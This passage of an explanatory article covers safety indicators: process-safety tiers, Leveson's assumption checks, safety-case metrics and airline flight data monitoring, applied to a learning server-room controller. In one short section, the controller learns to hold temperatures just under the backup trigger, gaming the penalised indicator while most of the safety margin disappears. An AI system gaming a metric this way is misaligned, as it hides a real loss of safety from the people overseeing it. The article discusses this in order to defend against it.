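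The archive has to include everything needed to run the old version, such as its software and the constants that scale its inputs. Even then, the comparison covers only the controller. If a filter clogs, the archived and current versions may output identical actions while the room's safety margin shrinks, so engineers also have to measure the distance to the limit directly.

Before replacing the archived version after a legitimate change to the plant, operators should record how much margin has been lost with the current version and count that loss against the total they allow. Otherwise ten replacements, each running 0.3 °C warmer than the last, would use up the margin just as the monthly updates did.

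## Which safety indicators change before an accident?

Margin also depends on things outside the controller, such as whether the backup cooling starts and how recently anyone inspected it. Companies that handle dangerous chemicals track these with safety indicators, mostly counts and percentages that managers review regularly. A leading indicator should change before an accident, while a lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened. The evidence below comes from human organisations, a worked aviation example and software tests, not from a controller learning on a plant.

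### Where leading ends and lagging begins

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classifies indicators by how the information is obtained. Leading indicators, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule, come from routine checks on whether staff are carrying out key tasks. Lagging indicators come from events in which a safeguard failed, even if nobody was hurt, so HSE counts near misses as lagging. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, puts near misses in a separate category and finds no clear line between leading and lagging indicators among the less serious events.

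Much of this disagreement goes away once an engineer specifies which failure the indicator is meant to track. If a server room's backup cooling starts because the room is too warm, the main controller has already failed to keep it cool. The backup's activation is a lagging indicator of the controller's performance and a leading indicator of overheated servers.

HSE recommends pairing leading and lagging indicators for each important safeguard. If the leading indicators are on target but failures continue, the safeguard is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators are poor but there are no failures, HSE concludes that they probably measure something too far from the control that matters. That conclusion is risky when failures are rare. If a pump fails once in five years on average, 82% of years pass without a failure. If neglect triples the failure rate, 55% of years still pass without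 one, so a manager who drops a leading indicator after one year without a failure may be discarding a correct warning.

### From major releases to overdue inspections

After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended a common standard for process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, sorts these indicators into four tiers in its *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, 2021). The cost thresholds below are from the Center for Chemical Process Safety's 2018 guide.

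| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A fire costing the company $100,000 or more, or an official evacuation of the community |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire costing from $2,500 up to $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | An automatic shutdown that stops a tank from overflowing |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Overdue inspections, audit findings |

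API's tiers include smaller events because serious releases are too rare for one plant to learn much from them, while smaller events are common enough to show a trend. HSE adds that chance often decides whether a failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome. The top two tiers have standard definitions so that companies can report them publicly and compare results. Each company defines its own indicators for the lower tiers, which API intends for use within individual facilities.

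The definitions capture sudden releases better than slow ones. A release qualifies by quantity only if enough material escapes within one hour. A leak that stays just below the lower threshold does not qualify for either of the top two tiers on quantity alone, even if it continues for months. A plant that wants to catch slow leaks therefore also has to track the total amount lost.

### Do small events predict large ones?

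Small events can predict large ones only if they have causes in common. A rise in leaking pump seals may warn of a major seal failure, but it is little help in predicting whether someone will overfill a tank. According to an API presentation, some companies used to judge process safety by their occupational injury figures. But a plant can reduce injuries by preventing falls from ladders without making its reactors any safer.

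*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) concludes that decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs and minor leaks, have produced little progress. As an example, Leveson reports that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle programme before the loss of Columbia in 2003, but none of them helped to predict the accident. This evidence consists of one expert's judgement and one failure seen in hindsight. A fair test would also include organisations that had the same warning signs but no accident.

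Such a test needs a lot of data. Suppose plants with few Tier 3 events have a serious accident once in 100 years on average, and plants with many have one every 50 years. Researchers would need about 1,800 plant-years from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive. With 100 plants, that takes more than 36 years. A study of a few plants over five years would probably find no relation even if one existed.

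Even a valid indicator of this kind would predict accidents poorly at a single plant. In the same example, plants with many Tier 3 events would have no serious accident in 98% of years. The count could still help a company decide where to send inspectors.

### Checking the assumptions behind a safety judgement

Leveson proposes indicators specific to each system. Engineers start from the hazards, work out how each could arise, and write down the assumptions on which they judged the system safe. They then ask whether each assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She avoids probability estimates at this stage because they are often badly wrong. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the assumed failure rate was one in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

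For every assumption that could fail, the engineers specify how and when to check it and what to do if it has failed. They agree on the action in advance because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. Leveson suggests that the person responsible for this process may need to be independent of the project's managers.

Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. If faster aircraft enter service, engineers know which calculations to repeat. The designers also made assumptions about people, including that airlines trained pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with air traffic control. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, this had long been false at one of the airlines involved, and apparently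 nobody was checking.

An assumption can also provide a fixed reference. At the Bhopal chemical plant in India, staff were supposed to keep a toxic liquid cool. When the plant turned off the refrigeration, probably to save money, it also raised the high-temperature alarm threshold. A check against the original storage temperature would have detected the change, whereas the adjusted alarm gave no early warning. But the check would have helped only if someone had acted on it. An audit two years before the 1984 disaster had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company did not make sure that the plant fixed them.

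Leveson says that her evidence that the method is practical is anecdotal. In a trial at a drinking-water plant, a related method identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and staff adopted 14. The trial shows that staff found some of the signs useful, but not that the signs precede accidents.

### Four assumptions for a learning controller

Suppose the server room's backup cooling starts automatically at 26.5 °C. After a power cut, no cooling runs until a technician starts a generator, which takes ten minutes, and the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute. Engineers could attach these checks to the controller:

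| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup starts no more than four times a year on average | Fewer than four starts in a quarter | At every start | Pause learning and restore the archived controller |
| After a power cut, the room stays below 27 °C for at least ten minutes | Average daily peak below 25.0 °C | Weekly | Restore a cooler setting |
| The controller meets only the weather and loads covered by its tests | Compare current conditions with the test set | Hourly | Switch to a fixed controller |
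| Alarm points and reward weights stay as approved | Compare them with a locked copy | After every update | Restore them and review the change |

The limit on backup starts matters because the backup can fail. If it fails once in 100 starts, four starts a year mean one failure every 25 years on average, and 12 a year mean one about every eight years. The risk triples even though the backup is as reliable as before. If starts occur at random and average four a year, four or more will fall in the same quarter by chance about once every 13 years.

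In the slowly warming room, the temperature check would fail on about day 100, when a third of the margin is gone. The check on the number of backup starts would probably not fail until about day 200, when two-thirds is gone. Counting demands on a safety system can therefore reveal a loss of margin later than a direct measurement would, but it may also reveal problems that the temperature does not, such as a faulty main pump.

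### Indicators tied to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links each indicator to part of that argument, so that an out-of-range value is evidence against a specific claim. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation the metric covers.

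One example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. A safeguard disengages the network when its estimates become unreliable. In 32 hypothetical tests, the safeguard worked 24 times, or 75%. The safety indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. After the operator relaxes the safeguard to get aircraft off the runway faster, the safeguard fails four times in ten by the original standard.

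Denney and Pai combine the tests with the new results to get a success rate of

(24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 71%

They also raise their estimate of how often runway markings are obscured, from 5% to 6.7%. The calculated chance of the aircraft leaving the side of the runway then rises by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category. After the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000. That is 15 times the baseline and above the permitted level, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

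Denney and Pai insist that the operator keep counting failures against the original requirement. Under the relaxed requirement, some of the four failures might no longer count.

The numbers are illustrative, and the small samples make them unreliable. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would fail three or more of ten tests in 47% of samples, so the indicator would often be out of range even if nothing had changed. It would fail four or more in 22% of samples. Denney and Pai's software currently uses only the average estimates, without their uncertainty. Old test results also dilute new ones, as in the drift detector DDM. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a trend to the risk ratio, the current risk divided by the approved baseline.

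### When people or programs work to the indicator

People with an incentive to improve an indicator can sometimes do so without reducing the risk. Suppose 20 of a plant's 100 safety-critical inspections are overdue and a manager extends the deadline for 15 of them. The overdue share falls from 20% to 5%, although no more inspections have been done. Counting overdue inspections by their original due dates would prevent this. CCPS asks for indicators that are independent of pressure to achieve a particular result, and HSE wants the management team, rather than the person who does the work, to set the tolerances. Having managers set them helps less if their bonuses depend on the indicator.

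A learning controller can do the same without intending to deceive. If engineers penalize each backup start in its reward, the controller may learn to hold the daily peaks at 26.4 °C, just below the trigger. The backup never starts, but four-fifths of the margin is gone. The penalty may still be useful because it discourages even warmer operation, but engineers then need separate evidence of safety, such as the weekly temperature check in the table.

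Leaving an indicator out of the reward does not fully protect it from being optimised. If engineers try several controller versions and always install the one with the best indicator score, they are still optimising for that score. Inspections at random times and independent sensors reduce this problem, because a version is less likely to do well on them by exploiting a gap in the usual check.

### How many indicators are too many?

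HSE recommends a few indicators for the main risks, warning that busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. Leveson wants the list to cover every critical assumption, which can make it very long. An early version of her method identified 250 risks in NASA's reorganised shuttle safety management, but she says most of them needed no continual assessment because design changes or contingency plans could deal with them.

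Sorting the checks by urgency resolves much of this conflict. The temperature needs checking often, but an assumption about the building's maximum load needs checking only when someone proposes new equipment. Senior managers can see a short summary while engineers keep the full list.

HSE describes a traffic-light system for summarizing indicators, in which a site turns red if any of its plants is red. If each of 40 independent indicators is red 5% of the time by chance, the site will be red 87% of the time, and managers will probably stop reacting. Requiring all 40 to be red would be much worse, because one failed safeguard can be enough to cause an accident. The summary would stay useful with stricter thresholds for each indicator or extra weight for the most critical ones, which HSE also suggests.

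### A proposal for software operations

In 2026, Krasnovsky proposed a software monitor to measure movement towards the boundary Rasmussen described. The monitor compares the current mix of first attempts and retries with a stored reference. It also calculates which limit the software would reach first if it kept moving in the same direction, but not how soon.

A stored reference is useful only if the measurements continue to measure the same thing. Engineers often split or replace software components, which can change what a counter includes. In eight recorded runs, a monitor that kept the original list of components made 48 wrong decisions about limits in 129 assessments. Two monitors that updated the list each made 304 assessments, all correct.

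Krasnovsky also tested control charts on 250 gradual shifts of processor use between components. A chart based on the logarithms of the ratios between components' shares detected the shifts about 50 seconds sooner on average than one based on the shares alone, but gave nine false alarms compared with six. With a stricter threshold that made the number of false alarms equal, it detected the shifts about 39 seconds sooner.

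The proposal has not yet been tested as a way to prevent failures. Krasnovsky scripted the faults in the recorded runs and has not checked the projected paths against later behavior. It is also not known whether engineers using the monitor would intervene in time, or would interrupt useful work too often.

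## What has flight data monitoring shown about trending small deviations?

Airlines have watched for small deviations since the 1970s, when they began comparing routine flights with preset limits. An international standard has required this practice, called flight data monitoring, since 2005 for commercial aircraft above 27 tonnes. The programmes monitor human crews, not learning controllers, but the difficulty is similar, because a fleet's pilots could all start to land slightly harder without any single flight looking dangerous. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) helped to develop the method, and its *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) explains how a programme works.

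### From the recorder to a decision

Besides its crash-protected recorder, an aircraft usually carries a second recorder whose data staff can easily retrieve by swapping a memory card or using a wireless link. Software on the ground searches each flight's data for exceedances, which airlines also call events. An exceedance occurs when a measurement crosses a preset value, and most of these values lie inside the aircraft's operating limits.

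One such event is an unstable approach, in which the aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high, out of line or with its flaps or landing gear in the wrong position. Data4Safety, a data-sharing programme coordinated by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets 12 criteria for the last 1,000 feet of the descent in *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022). Two of them appear here with their severity levels.

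| | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Descent rate | Above 1,200 feet a minute for 5 seconds | Above 1,500 feet a minute for 3 seconds |
| Airspeed | More than 20 knots above the reference speed for 3 seconds | More than 35 knots above it for 3 seconds |
| Severity between 1,000 and 500 feet | Level 1 | Level 2A |
| Severity below 500 feet | Level 2B | Level 3 |

The reference speed is the landing speed for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. An approach counts as unstable if it meets three criteria above 500 feet, or one below 500 feet. For example, descending at 1,300 feet a minute for six seconds is a level 1 event at 800 feet, which doesn't make the approach unstable by itself, but a level 2B event at 400 feet, which does.

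On a standard three-degree path at 140 knots, an aircraft descends at about 740 feet a minute, so a fleet's average descent rate could rise considerably before events became common. A tighter threshold would reveal the rise sooner, but Data4Safety found that thresholds such as 1,000 feet a minute for three seconds produced many false positives.

An analyst next checks that each event is real. A faulty accelerometer may read 1.3 g on a parked aircraft instead of 1.0 g, which would make every landing look harder than it was. A filter can also remove the brief peaks that reveal a hard landing. Analysts therefore compare related readings. When the nose rises at take-off, for example, the records should also show the elevator moving and the vertical acceleration increasing. The CAA recommends keeping false events in the database, marked as invalid, because they help staff improve the software.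 Staff can then compare the rate of valid events, such as hard landings per 1,000 landings, between months, runways and aircraft.

*Breaking the Silos* (2024), from EOFDM, a voluntary forum of European operators, points out that flight data show at best what happened, not why. Someone therefore has to ask the crew, and pilots will be reluctant to explain a mistake if they could lose their jobs for it. EOFDM's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022) says that European Union rules require a flight data monitoring programme to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of its data.

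In larger airlines, the person who contacts the crew is often a member of the pilots' association. The CAA provides a sample agreement under which the airline does not normally identify crews. If a pilot triggers events repeatedly, the association's representative can invite that pilot to take extra training. If a pilot has seriously endangered an aircraft, the association will normally consider lifting the pilot's anonymity. The monitoring group also tracks how many calls the representatives make, since pilots might take the calls less seriously if they were too frequent.

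In one case from the CAA, analysts noticed a go-around (an abandoned landing) in which the crew raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after selecting the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to its next simulator checks and found that crews easily forgot the gear if one pilot missed the "positive climb" call. After such a change, staff should keep monitoring both the original problem and related measures, in case the risk has moved elsewhere.

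### Why airlines store measurements from every flight

Many programmes also store a set of measurements from every flight, including flights without events. These might include the speed over the runway threshold, the touchdown point and the peak vertical acceleration at landing. The CAA considers such measurements most useful for finding trends before event rates change significantly.

The CAA's example of landing accelerations, with around 3,000 values each for captains and first officers, can be used to show why. A single normal distribution did not fit the combined data, but separate ones fitted each group. First officers averaged 1.75 g with a variance of 0.039, so the standard deviation was 0.197 g. To set a trigger that only one landing in 2,000 should exceed, an analyst calculates

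trigger = 1.75 + 3.291 × 0.197 = 2.40 g

(The guide gives 2.38 g, probably because of rounding.) The table shows how the number of crossings changes if the mean rises and the standard deviation stays the same.

| Mean at landing | Landings above 2.0 g, per 1,000 | Landings above 2.4 g, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 g | 103 | 0.5 |
| 1.80 g | 156 | 1.2 |
| 1.85 g | 224 | 2.7 |
| 1.95 g | 400 | 11 |

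A rise of 0.05 g, a quarter of a standard deviation, increases crossings of the nearer threshold by half but more than doubles crossings of the distant one. If a distant threshold is z standard deviations above the mean, a small shift of δ standard deviations multiplies crossings by roughly exp(zδ). Here that gives a factor of 2.3, close to the exact value of 2.4. Real landings may not follow a normal distribution so far from the mean, so the factor is only a guide.

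The crossings more than double, from 0.5 to 1.2 per 1,000 landings, but they remain so rare that detecting the rise takes roughly 10,000 landings, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Although these severe events matter more to safety than ordinary landings do, the same shift can be detected from the average acceleration in about 100 landings if the original mean is accurately known.

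### When the trigger follows the fleet

If an airline recalculated its one-in-2,000 trigger every year from the latest landings, the trigger would become a moving baseline. Once the mean had risen to 1.85 g, the recalculated trigger would be 2.50 g and the event rate would return to 0.5 per 1,000.

Data4Safety sets its low-thrust limit in a similar way, at the lowest 1% of engine-speed readings for each aircraft-engine combination, which makes different types comparable. But if analysts kept recalculating the limit from recent flights, about 1% of readings would always fall below it, even if every crew began using less thrust.

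Airlines have good reasons to change some event definitions. The CAA advises them to match event limits to their operating procedures, update the limits when the procedures change, and keep the old limits to refer to when they examine past trends. An airline that has stored its raw flight data can also apply the old and new limits to the same flights, which shows how much of a change in event counts comes from the new limits rather than from how crews fly.

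Drift in crew behavior can be measured against the operating procedures. Crews at small, separate bases tend to develop local practices, and the CAA suggests using flight data to correct this "operational drift". This works only if managers don't rewrite the procedures to match the local practices.

### Grouping flights, and small fleets

UK accident investigators examined a Boeing 767's hard landing at Bristol and found that its operator had an unusually high rate of hard landings on Runway 09. The operator had compared airports but not individual runways, and Bristol as a whole did not stand out. It had also never set a rate of hard landings above which it would act. The CAA now recommends analysing landings by runway and setting such limits.

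Dividing flights into finer groups leaves fewer in each, however, so event rates vary more by chance, and small fleets have few flights to begin with. Suppose five aircraft each land four times a day, and 2 in every 1,000 landings trigger an event. The fleet makes 600 landings in a 30-day month and expects 1.2 events. By chance alone, 30% of months will have no events and 12% will have three or more, a rate of at least 5 per 1,000. With 100 aircraft, the monthly rate would stay between about 1.2 and 2.8 per 1,000 in 95% of months.

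The CAA suggests that small operators pool their data with similar ones. It also says that most trends should be present for at least eight quarters before an analyst relies on the estimate. Two years is a long time to wait if the margin is shrinking, which is another reason to examine every landing, not only the events. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small fleet, because colleagues may recognise a flight even without its date.

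Noisy rates can make a remedy look effective when it isn't. If the manager of the five aircraft orders extra training after a month with three events, the next month will probably have fewer, even if the training had no effect.

### Do these programmes reduce incidents?

The CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project Part 1* (2012) looked for measurements that could warn of a runway excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. The CAA concentrated on landing overruns and worked with one airline and a software company, Aerobytes. Darby's *Exploiting Runway Excursion Precursors* (2013) reports that the team took 20 measurements from each of 587 summer flights and 250 winter flights by Airbus A320s. The team recommended recording an event when, for example, an aircraft touches down more than 2,500 feet past the runway threshold or with less than 4,000 feet of runway left.

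The project showed that an airline can calculate such warning signs from its ordinary records. It also revealed practical problems, such as the need for separate measures for approaches with and without precise vertical guidance. But it was far too small to show an effect on overruns. Even if none of the 837 flights overran, the true rate could be as high as one in 279, by the rule of three. Darby describes no comparison of overruns before and after monitoring.

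Data4Safety tested whether its definition of an unstable approach worked consistently, using a much larger sample of about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. It did not test whether airlines that monitor such approaches have fewer accidents. The result applies only to jets above 27 tonnes.

The CAA makes a stronger claim for helicopters. It ran a trial with an operator of five Super Pumas over the North Sea, then a second that added another operator and another type of helicopter. It concluded that the first trial had demonstrated "real safety benefits", and cites the industry's voluntary adoption of monitoring as a measure of success. Its guide describes safety problems that the operator found and addressed, but gives no incident rates. Voluntary adoption is good evidence that operators found the data useful, but weaker evidence that accidents became rarer.

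A convincing study would compare airlines that started monitoring at different times, because aircraft and training have also improved over the years. It would also have to count outcomes that airlines recorded in the same way before and after monitoring began, such as structural damage. It could not use exceedances, because an airline without a monitoring programme has no count of them.

### Deviations that nobody has defined

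Event detection finds only what someone has defined. EAFDM, a group of European aviation authorities, says in *Developing Standardised FDM-Based Indicators* (2016) that its own standard indicators capture only known unsafe situations. Poorly chosen thresholds add to the problem. Oehling and Barry explain in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* that staff soon notice a threshold that is too tight, because they have to investigate the false events. A threshold that is too wide may go unnoticed, because people rarely review flights without events.

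Oehling and Barry searched 1.2 million flights for unusual ones without defining events in advance. They treated each flight as a point whose coordinates were 60 safety-related measurements. A flight received a high probability of being an outlier if it had far fewer flights close to it than its neighbours did. The airline's review pilots then assessed the top outliers in the same way as ordinary events and found types of safety-relevant occurrence that the airline's mature programme had missed.

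Earlier studies used far fewer flights. In one that Oehling and Barry describe, a learning program labelled 518 of 629 automatic landings as normal, leaving 111 for experts to examine. Another program reproduced 84% of the findings of conventional monitoring on 1,518 flights.

Outlier detection is poor at finding slow erosion because it compares flights with one another. If every crew lands 0.05 g harder, all the flights shift together and none becomes an outlier. Oehling and Barry intend their method to complement fixed thresholds. A programme looking for gradual change would still need to compare the whole distribution with one from an earlier period.

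### What a learning controller could borrow

A plant could copy the airlines' record-keeping quite directly. For the server room, engineers would store the peak temperature, weather, load and controller version every day, whether or not anything went wrong. They could set graded triggers at 25.5, 26.0 and 26.5 °C and keep the original trigger definitions when they add new ones.

The CAA wants the leader of a monitoring team to be able to make recommendations independently of line management, and a plant could arrange the same. Technicians who report the controller's odd behavior may also need protection from punishment.

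Engineers can't ask a crew why a controller slowed the fans, but they can rerun an archived version of the controller with altered inputs to find out which reading changed its decision. Nobody can repeat that experiment exactly with a pilot. However, a pilot can mention something no sensor recorded, such as a confusing instruction from air traffic control, whereas a controller has no information beyond its inputs.

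The greatest difference is the amount of comparable data. An airline with 100 aircraft, each making four landings a day, would collect the 100 landings from the earlier calculation in about six hours, although landings on the same day are not fully independent because they share weather. The server room has one peak a day, so detecting an equally small shift would take more than three months. Adding rooms helps less than adding aircraft if the same learning controller runs them all, because one update can shift the peak in every room at once.
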